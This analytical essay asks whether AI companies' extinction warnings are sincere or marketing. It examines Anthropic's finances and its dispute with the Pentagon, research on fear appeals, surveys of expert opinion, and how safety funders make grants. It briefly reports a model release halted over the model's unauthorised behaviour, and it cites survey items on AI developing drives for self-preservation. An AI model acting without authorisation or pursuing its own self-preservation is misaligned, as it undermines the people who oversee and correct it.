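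Investors paid less for each dollar of Anthropic's sales at its offering than in late 2025, though a large premium from fear might be expected to make them pay more. In late 2025 Anthropic's value of $183 billion was about 33 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. At the offering price it was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times the equivalent figure for 2026. These multiples usually fall as a young company grows, so the comparison cannot rule out a premium, but sales growth is enough to explain the rise in value. SpaceX also raised about $86 billion in June with far fewer pages of warnings, though xAI is only part of its business and Elon Musk has often called AI dangerous.

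A reputation for reliability may well bring in customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has said businesses want models they can control and understand, and businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue at the time. But this differs from the benefit critics have in mind, because a bank can choose Claude for making fewer mistakes without having any opinion about human extinction.

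### What Anthropic has lost

Anthropic's clearest loss came in a dispute that had little to do with extinction. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, but it refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued.

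The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, but the supply-chain label also threatened its sales to firms that work for the military. The government had made its threats in advance, and Anthropic could have avoided the penalty by agreeing to the terms. Its refusal is therefore much closer to a costly signal than any essay is. The refusal probably also pleased some customers and recruits, so the net cost is uncertain. It shows that Anthropic would accept a penalty to keep two particular limits, but not that its executives believe AI could kill everyone.

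The government has imposed a loss on Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The legal publication Lawfare has described the resulting arrangement as a licensing system in practice. The arrangement also led OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6.

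Anthropic's forced withdrawal of the models is relevant to whether companies benefit commercially from giving warnings. A company that keeps telling governments its products are dangerous gives them a reason to take those products off the market, and this order came less than two weeks after Anthropic had filed for its share sale. The warnings may not have caused the order, since the administration and the company were already in conflict. Because Anthropic had no choice, the withdrawal is not evidence about its sincerity.

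The loss was probably modest. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of the year. At that rate, 19 days without any sales would have cost about $1.7 billion, but the company was still selling its other models.

Warnings can also hurt a company in court. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, Moran reports. Whatever the merits of the case, Anthropic's own warnings will make it difficult to argue that the danger was unforeseen. Just before the listing, about 80 researchers, executives and academics called the company reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). A company that had never promised to be careful would be less exposed to that criticism.

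*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic has also often chosen to give up revenue, or much of its lead, for the sake of its mission. Amodei has said, for example, that Anthropic lost a large part of a several-month lead by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

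The most recent case is the six-week delay, which Amodei argues is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the end of October, Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year, or $9.3 billion every six weeks. If the next model would raise sales by 10%, getting it six weeks late would cost about $930 million in sales. But a 1% rise in the share price adds about $13 billion to the company's value. If the delay improved Anthropic's reputation among investors even slightly, *g* could easily be larger than *c*, and an insincere company would have delayed too.

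Anthropic also delayed partly to protect itself. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company used the time partly to guard its model weights, the numbers that make a model work, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The weights are among the most valuable things Anthropic owns, so even a company that cared only about money would want to stop rivals from stealing them.

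Nobody outside Anthropic can be sure how much work stopped during its pretraining pause. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. That is a reasonable argument that Anthropic didn't lie outright, but much weaker evidence that it didn't time the pause for its own convenience.

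OpenAI's halt to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, which KTVU lists, is easier to observe because customers were waiting for the product. OpenAI said its researchers had raised safety concerns and that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. However, a model that acts without authorisation is also a bad product, so a company without wider fears might have delayed it too.

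Anthropic has so far easily absorbed any financial cost of its warnings, but there is little evidence that it has profited from them.

### Words and conduct

The most quoted figure on conduct is that safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July. Anthropic also published a 12% figure, which news outlets describe differently. Business Today reports that safety made up 12% of the research carried out by AI, while EconoTimes reports that research carried out by AI used 12% of all research computing. The 6% is safer to use because both outlets agree on it.

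The share of computing given to safety should depend on how much danger the next hour of computing would remove, so it need not match the size of the risk. Six percent is therefore not necessarily too low for a company whose chief executive puts the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%. But even allowing for the safety work that the 6% leaves out, Anthropic gave most of its research computing to making AI more capable.

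One week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose it. But a company that cared only about its image would hardly have published the number, since OpenAI and Google had published nothing comparable that could embarrass them. Anthropic says it would expect the figures to change if companies coordinated on slowing down. That makes the larger effort conditional on what rivals do, which either a sincere company afraid of falling behind or an insincere one looking for an excuse might want.

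Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 of its 5,300 employees (roughly 2%) to safety and security, announced in November, was more concrete. It was a real sacrifice, particularly because the group included some senior technical leaders, but it did not change the company's direction.

Critics also point to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The release did not break any promise, because Amodei had proposed that companies coordinate and take enough time to make models safe, and had explicitly said that pacing did not mean halting training. In its filing, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. But the release does show that Anthropic had given up very little as a result of the September essay by the time the company appeared before investors.

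In the essay, Anthropic made one promise that outsiders could check, which was to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says the companies have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. The testing group METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic from August to October. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic removed from the published version of the findings most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Letting critical outsiders in at all is more than talk, but Anthropic still decided what the public could read.

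Anthropic's newer promise is weaker. The company says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work immediately. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety, and Tech Trenches points out that Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone will check.

OpenAI's record shows why such checks matter. In July 2023 it promised that, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then would go to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and said the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power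 it needed. OpenAI then broke up the team.

Even if OpenAI had kept its word, the promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of whatever it had later. If the company's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of the total after three years. The 20% also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, because one was a promise to a single team and the other an estimate of what all safety research used in a week. But if the report is right, OpenAI won praise in 2023 for a commitment that cost it very little, as the marketing view predicts.

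### Do share prices reward fear?

If warnings about AI raised share prices in general, it might be possible to see the effect in the stock market. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, studied a related question: whether investors demand a higher return on shares that are sensitive to news about AI risk. The method had four main steps:

1. Shen collected 7,787 articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, published between January 2016 and December 2025, that contained at least one term connected with AI and one connected with risk.
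2. A statistical program grouped words that tend to appear together and found 18 recurring subjects. Shen kept 14 and matched them to seven kinds of AI risk listed in a catalogue from MIT.
3. Four of the seven kinds had enough matching news to produce a daily measure. For each company, Shen estimated how strongly its shares moved when there was unexpectedly much or little news of each kind.
4. Shen then compared the returns of the most and least sensitive shares, allowing for other well-known influences on returns.

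Only news about misinformation made a consistent difference. Shares that did best when such news increased earned 0.49% to 0.57% more a month than those that did worst, or about 6% to 7% a year. The result held in all 30 versions of one of the main tests. Shen found no reliable effect for privacy and security, malicious use, or social and environmental harm. Shen could not test discrimination, harm from the way people interact with AI, or failures of AI systems themselves, because there was no usable daily measure for these three. System failures are the category closest to what Amodei and Hubinger warn about.

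The misinformation result is also less relevant than it sounds. The measure peaked when newspapers were reporting on the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, so Shen interprets a rise as a sign that AI policy was becoming clearer. Some companies, especially those that invest heavily, do well when policy is clear and badly when it isn't. Investors want a higher return for taking that risk, which means a lower share price today for the same expected profits. So even this result doesn't suggest that frightening people about AI makes a company more valuable.

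The study cannot answer the question for Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither had publicly traded shares in the period it covers. Investors set their values in occasional private deals, after seeing new sales figures and models as well as warnings. Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic, but their share prices also depend on other businesses, such as advertising and shopping. Shen also measured how much a newspaper wrote about AI risks, whoever had raised them, which doesn't show how investors respond when a company warns about its own product.

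Now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, researchers could test this more directly by measuring how the shares move on days when its executives issue warnings, then subtracting the movement expected from the wider market's performance. They would need many such days, because other events can also move the price. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9%, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. But MSCI was adding the company to its global share indexes at the close that day, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares. An analyst had also published a higher estimate of Anthropic's sales.

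Suppose a warning typically raises the share price by 2%, while other causes move it up or down by about 8% on an ordinary day. Averaging over many warnings divides this noise by the square root of their number. With 64 warnings, the noise would fall to about 1%, and a 2% effect would begin to be detectable. Collecting that many would take more than five years, even at one major warning a month.

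### Updating on words and on acts

Until such data exist, people have to weigh the evidence case by case. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this consistently. It multiplies the odds someone starts with by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one view than under the other:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if sincere ÷ chance of the evidence if marketing)

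Suppose a legislator thinks a company's warnings are equally likely to be sincere or marketing, and the chief executive then gives a speech about extinction. If 90% of sincere companies and 90% of cynical ones would give such a speech, the legislator should multiply the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, which leaves the chance of sincerity at 50%. The legislator would learn nothing about the company's motive from further speeches of this kind either.

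Next, the company gives up a valuable contract to keep a safety rule. Suppose 40% of sincere companies would do this but only 10% of cynical ones. The ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, and the chance that the company is sincere is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%.

A more sceptical legislator who started at odds of 1 to 4 would reach only 1 to 1, or 50%, after the same act. The two could still reasonably disagree, though the act should have moved both in the same direction.

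The ratio is hard to choose. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms could justify a ratio near four as evidence that the company will accept losses for its principles, but a lower one as evidence that it believes AI could cause extinction. The six-week delay deserves a lower ratio because it also protected the company's property and earned it praise. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the first legislator's estimate from 50% to only 60%.

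The same calculation works for evidence against sincerity. Suppose 90% of cynical companies would release a new model ten days after calling for a slowdown, and 75% of sincere ones would too, for fear of falling behind. The ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.83. Multiplying by it lowers odds of 4 to 1 in favor of sincerity to about 3.3 to 1, which takes the chance of sincerity from 80% to 77%. On these assumptions the release is only weak evidence of insincerity, so how much it embarrassed Anthropic is a poor guide to how much it should count.

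The legislator also should not multiply the odds by four again for every further measure. Multiplying twice would raise even odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, but this is valid only if the two acts are independent. Anthropic announced its delay, its staff moves and its 14-day rule in the same essay, and it may have decided on them together. If a wish for good publicity could explain one, it could probably explain all three.

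## Does fear distort judgement about AI?

Even an honest warning can frighten people into a bad decision, which is why many logic textbooks treat appeals to fear as fallacies. Douglas Walton thought that was too simple, and in a 2000 book he defended many such appeals as ordinary reasoning about how to avoid harm.

### When fear is a good reason to act

In Walton's definition, a speaker who appeals to fear describes an outcome that frightens the audience, recommends an action, and argues that the action will avoid the outcome, according to Snoeck Henkemans (2001), in *Scare Tactics*, a review of the book. Innocenti (2007), in *Evaluating Fear Appeals*, gives his fuller version, which runs roughly as follows:

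1. If you do A, B will happen.
2. B would be very bad for you.
3. B is bad enough that it will probably frighten you.
4. Therefore, you should not do A.

A listener can ask whether there is a better way to avoid the feared outcome, or whether the recommended action has bad side effects. If the speaker has no good answers, the argument is weak. Walton called an argument fallacious only if it did something worse, such as preventing the discussion from reaching its goal. Walton (2000) therefore argued in *Evaluation of Cases* that the same appeal to fear can be reasonable in one conversation and fallacious in another. The danger of extinction may be a good reason for a legislator to read a bill, but it doesn't answer a scientist who asks whether a company ran its tests properly.

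An appeal to fear is a good argument if the threat is likely enough, severe enough, and reduced by the proposed action. As the title of *Big bang, low bar* suggests, a very severe threat deserves attention even if it is unlikely. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion justifies spending up to $10 million on a measure that removes the threat. But if a measure doesn't reduce the threat at all, spending on it isn't justified, however severe the threat is.

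Fear can be a reason to act, but it isn't evidence that a claim is true. *On The Concept "Argumentum Ad Baculum"* (2010) classes it as a fallacy to judge how plausible a claim is by how desirable it is. "Extinction would be terrible, so AI will probably cause it" commits this fallacy, as does the probably equally common "Extinction would be terrible, so it can't happen."

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview meets all three conditions fairly well. Outside evidence supported much of it, and flaws in browsers and operating systems expose enormous numbers of people. Early access gave vetted companies a chance to repair their software first. The warning meets the third condition least well because the head start was short, but the companies risked little by looking for flaws.

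Jacob Coxon's resignation post does worse. It had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini complained that Coxon named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should resign. Without such proposals, the post fails the third condition. Forlini also complained that Coxon produced no emails or screenshots to support his accusations, which makes it harder to judge how likely the danger is.

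In an interview, Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on capability work, so the complaint is a fairer criticism of the post than of him. In Walton's terms, the post is a weak argument for any particular action, but it isn't fallacious, because it didn't stop people from asking for more.

A speaker can also meet the third condition by asking for very little. Innocenti describes how Patrick Henry argued against the proposed US Constitution at Virginia's convention in 1788. He called its features "horribly frightful", but asked only for time to deliberate. He also staked his reputation on the warning, since he would look foolish if he had misjudged the danger. An AI researcher who asks for a public inquiry needs much less evidence than one who asks for a ban, because an inquiry does less harm if the fear turns out to be wrong.

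### What people do when they see no remedy

Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, explains why the missing remedy matters. *Scaring The Public* (Cummings, 2012) describes the model's steps. People first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If not, they ignore the message. If so, they become frightened and then judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

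People who answer yes to both questions try to control the danger. A smoker who believes that quitting is possible and prevents cancer tries to quit. People who doubt either point try to control their fear instead, for example by denying the danger. Others become fatalistic. Cummings cites a study of skin cancer warnings in which defensive and fatalistic thinking was more common among people who had never considered protecting themselves.

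If the model is right, the effect of an extinction warning will depend on whether readers can do anything about it. An engineer at OpenAI can resign or move to safety work, and a senator can draft a bill. A nurse who reads Coxon's post can do neither. She may decide that the warning is hype, or that humanity is doomed, and either conclusion lets her stop thinking about it. But a friend of Forlini's who covers arts and culture asked in a group chat what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse", and someone who asks that might still act on a good answer.

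### How strongly fear persuades

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 127 earlier articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each sample, some people had received a frightening message and others a milder one or none. The meta-analysis compared the groups' attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

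The average effect was modest but distinguishable from zero, at 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35) in the direction the message recommended. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message would be further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group.

Messages that told people they could carry out the advice, or that it would work, had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without such reassurance. The 21 samples that allowed a comparison showed no clear difference between high and moderate fear (−0.05, confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24).

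These results only partly support Witte's model. Messages without reassurance worked about half as well, but on average they did not backfire. *Threatening communication*, a stricter reanalysis, supports the model better. It used only studies that varied the threat and the remedy separately and measured what people did. In those studies, the threat had an effect (0.31) only when people had an effective way to respond. This is a fairer test of the model, but only six studies qualified. Both analyses suggest that Coxon would have done better to name a remedy, though the larger one gives less support to Forlini's prediction that his post was "more likely to create anxiety than change".

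Applying either figure to AI requires caution. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health, where the advice is usually something one person can do, such as getting vaccinated. In most samples, the researchers measured the effect within a day. Individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from superintelligence, and a campaign for a new law has to hold people's attention for months.

A more basic limit is that these studies measured persuasion, not accuracy. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, Smart and Fejer (1974) tested frightening messages about drugs. Messages about marijuana had little effect on people who used it (−0.17) or on people who didn't (−0.05). A message about a drug that didn't exist had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest in the whole collection. People with no experience of a danger have little to check a warning against, and nobody has experience of a superintelligent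 machine. This is only one experiment, and it doesn't show that unfamiliar dangers are imaginary, but it is a good reason for people new to the subject to distrust their first reaction to a frightening talk about AI.

A survey at Harvard found a similar pattern among newcomers. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

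That jump looks larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose by about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

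Confidence also rose, most of all among people who had known little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. That may be right, but a persuasive case can make people more confident whether or not it is correct. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker co-wrote the study. The results show that an hour of argument can change newcomers' views, but not whether their new views are more accurate.

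Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They report that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Witte's model would predict this, since people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of the species. They wrote before Coxon's post drew 150 million views, but those views don't amount to lasting action.

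None of this work tests whether warnings change how much people trust AI companies or how willing they are to use AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines how Americans' perceptions of AI risk relate to their trust and support for regulation. But it is a survey, so it cannot show that a warning changed anyone's view. People who already distrust technology companies may be more likely to believe that AI is dangerous.

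### Do warnings of extinction make people worry less about present harms?

Critics also fear that talk of extinction distorts judgement by drawing attention away from the harm AI does today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people across three online experiments. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions about one topic, which was either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same for every topic.

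Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and a dash means the article reports no figure.

| What people rated | Study 1: 3,000 Americans, February 2024 | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, May 2024 | Study 3: 4,800 Americans, June 2024 |
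|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, they increased it. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

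Only the −0.42 in the second study looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance. Without that correction, about three of the 69 would have passed the usual 5% threshold by luck even if all were false. The third study was larger, asked each person to rate every statement instead of one, and found no such drop. The drop was probably a fluke, though a small effect on how seriously people take present harms remains possible.

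In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentator concluded from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Her wording fits the evidence better, because participants read a few headlines once, and a person can give high ratings to both extinction and biased hiring software without having to choose between them.

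Legislatures, newsrooms and funders do have to make trade-offs, because hearing time, news space and grant money are limited. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers defended this by saying that other national and international bodies were already dealing with present harms. That may be true, but the summit's own discussions of risk still concentrated on one kind of danger.

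Researchers could test this by asking legislative staff to divide ten hearings among extinction, fraud, lost jobs and discrimination, after half of the staff had read a warning about extinction. They could also track which topics committees and editors drop when a warning like Coxon's gets heavy news coverage. The critics' claim about ordinary readers looks mostly wrong, but their claim about institutions remains open until someone runs studies like these.

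### Does a warning make a product more attractive?

Critics who say that talk of danger helps sell AI could point to research on television. In *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* (1996), Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested whether warning labels on violent programmes put viewers off, as if the programmes were tainted, or attracted them, as if the programmes were forbidden. They found that the labels increased interest.

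A later experiment with 900 people, from nine-year-olds to adults, helps to explain why. *Are warning labels a terrible idea?* (2012) reproduces its summary. Participants read descriptions of programmes with a warning label, a label that gave information but no advice, or no label, and rated how much they wanted to watch. Warnings made people of all ages more interested in the violent programmes, but plain information did not. The researchers attribute this to reactance, the tendency to want something more when someone seems to be limiting our freedom to have it. Gosselt et al. (2012), in *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect*, cite an overview suggesting that warnings attract children from about the age of eight but may put younger ones off.

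This is weak support for the claim about AI. Amodei tells governments that AI is dangerous, but he does not tell customers to stay away from Claude, so they have little to react against. The comparison is closer when a company withholds a product, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic did with Mythos. Even then, saying you would like to watch a violent film is very different from paying for software that may leak your company's files. A business also does not enjoy the risk of AI the way a viewer expects to enjoy a film's violence.

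Research on fear appeals suggests the opposite. On average, frightening messages move people towards the protective advice, which for a dangerous product would usually mean avoiding it. Investors may respond differently because they can profit from a product without using it, but neither line of research tested them.

Advertisers who use fear usually sell protection from the danger they show. Palomar College's *Appeal to Fear (Scare Tactics)* gives the example of a Goodyear advertisement that sells tyres by showing a baby in a car sliding on a wet road. Fear of AI should therefore help companies that test models for dangerous skills more than companies that build them. Anthropic sells AI but also presents itself as the careful developer, so fear might put some customers off AI altogether and lead others to choose Claude over its rivals. An experiment could separate these two effects by showing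 business buyers a warning about AI in general and recording whether they buy any AI and, if so, from which company.

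## How researchers and funders judge safety claims

An hour of argument about extinction changed the minds of some newcomers at Harvard, but AI experts seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people trained or working in machine learning and randomly assigned each to read one of four short texts. None of the texts changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount.

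### What AI experts believe

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. The list also included around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), both before and after reading. The table gives their answers to seven of the statements before reading. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

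| Statement | Share who agreed | Average: safety researchers | Average: academics | Average: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
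| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The answers formed two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that humans could turn it off and that others overstated the risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view, and its supporters wanted AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected AI to develop drives of its own and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

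The clusters overlap more than these labels suggest. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% agreed with both. An expert can think that Coxon and Hubinger exaggerate and still want somebody to study the problem. For a donor, the finding that 17% thought safety work often wastes time may be more informative than any estimate of extinction risk.

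The sample is small and probably not representative. People who already cared about safety may have been more likely to answer, and the 77% amounts to only about 8% of everyone Field invited. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests they come from seven people. Opinions have probably also changed since the survey. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, and many of the others would probably answer differently after the results of 2026.

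Field also asked how well people knew some of the ideas behind the warnings. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

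Another explanation is that people who worry about AI read more about it. Safety researchers also learn these terms at work, so even a few of them could produce part of the pattern. In any case, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was weak (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

The reading experiment could have helped decide between these explanations. If ignorance causes scepticism, reading about the danger should reduce it. Opinions did shift slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because the texts took less than five minutes to read. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

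The three texts were very different. Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* compares AI with nuclear fusion, and Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* warns about several technologies. The third text came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future. For comparison, Field used a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

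Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. Some objected to arguments that extend a trend on a graph, probably with Aschenbrenner in mind. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length in physics. Russell's text may have done better because it argues from how AI works or because respondents respected him. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

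In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the psychologist Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers about the risks. Field, who took the objections for the 2025 survey from 42 of those interviews, reports that Gates similarly found that researchers preferred technical texts by people in their own field to philosophical ones. Safety advocates who want to persuade engineers should therefore probably show them experiments before talking about superintelligence. But engineers can like a text without being persuaded by it, as happened with Russell's.

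Larger surveys have similar problems. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues offered $50 for ten minutes to 8,000 people who had written machine-learning papers, and only 120 agreed. They also surveyed 400 American voters, who rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. The researchers admit they cannot tell which group is closer to the truth. Experts may play down risks their own work creates, and voters may overrate vivid ones such as terrorism. Katja Grace's later survey reached thousands of AI researchers, and Field reports that roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

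These surveys show that concern is common among people who build AI, though they disagree about how much of it is justified. A funder cannot use the surveys to decide which of two research groups deserves a grant.

### How Coefficient Giving finds grants

Coefficient Giving usually looks for projects itself instead of waiting for applications, according to Manifund. In Project Tailwind, for example, it publishes a list of organisations it would like somebody to start. Founders then send in proposals, and an automatic filter removes any that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated. New organisations get the smallest grants, so Coefficient can see what a group achieves before risking a larger sum. Coefficient also takes applications for training programmes and events, and promises a decision within three months.

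Applicants have a reason to oversell their work, as Oliver Habryka, founder of the funding platform Lightcone Commons, points out in a passage quoted in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Funders that look for projects instead of waiting for applications have a clear advantage here, because people who did not ask for money have had less time to prepare a pitch. But staff are more likely to find people they already know, and a funder that has chosen the problem in advance is less likely to hear that it chose the wrong one.

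Coefficient's grants are also getting bigger. Its main AI fund lists 189 grants in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 in 2026 up to November, averaging $3.2 million excluding the $160 million grant to Resolution. Coefficient has 43 grantmaking staff on AI teams, so it can probably examine each grant more closely than a fund that relies on part-time evaluators, but a mistaken grant now costs it about twice as much on average.

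### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines opinions

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks part-time evaluators, called recommenders, to advise its donors. In 2025 there were twelve. Six were on the main track, and three each were on tracks devoted to freedom and fairness. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the method, which works roughly like this:

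1. An applicant asks for a "speculation grant", a quick grant from one of about 40 people with budgets of their own. Anyone who gets one is guaranteed an evaluation in the main process.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good every extra dollar would do. The curve usually falls, because a group spends its first money on what it needs most.
3. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
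4. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much the donor values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. Software works out the grants that follow from all these curves, and the donor makes the final decision.

Mowshowitz describes the same method at Lightcone Commons, where everyone takes turns giving money to the group they currently value most. Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $200,000 to give away in steps of $100,000. The table shows how many points of value each sees in a group's first and second $100,000.

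| Group | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | 10, then 6 | 8, then 3 |
| Training programme | 7, then 4 | 2, then 1 |
| Policy group | 3, then 2 | 9, then 7 |

Ana first gives $100,000 to the laboratory, and Ben gives $100,000 to the policy group. Ana would get only 6 points from giving the laboratory more, so she gives her second $100,000 to the training programme, for 7 points. Ben would have given the laboratory its first $100,000, but Ana has already done so. He would get only 3 points from giving it more, so he gives another $100,000 to the policy group, for 7 points. The laboratory and the training programme end up with $100,000 each, and the policy group gets $200,000.

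Ben gave the laboratory nothing, although he thought it almost as good as the policy group. Published grants can be just as hard to interpret. In 2025, recommenders on the freedom track gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $1,561,000, and those on the main track gave it only $46,000. The main-track recommenders may have thought less of the institute, or they may have liked it but expected the freedom track to fund it.

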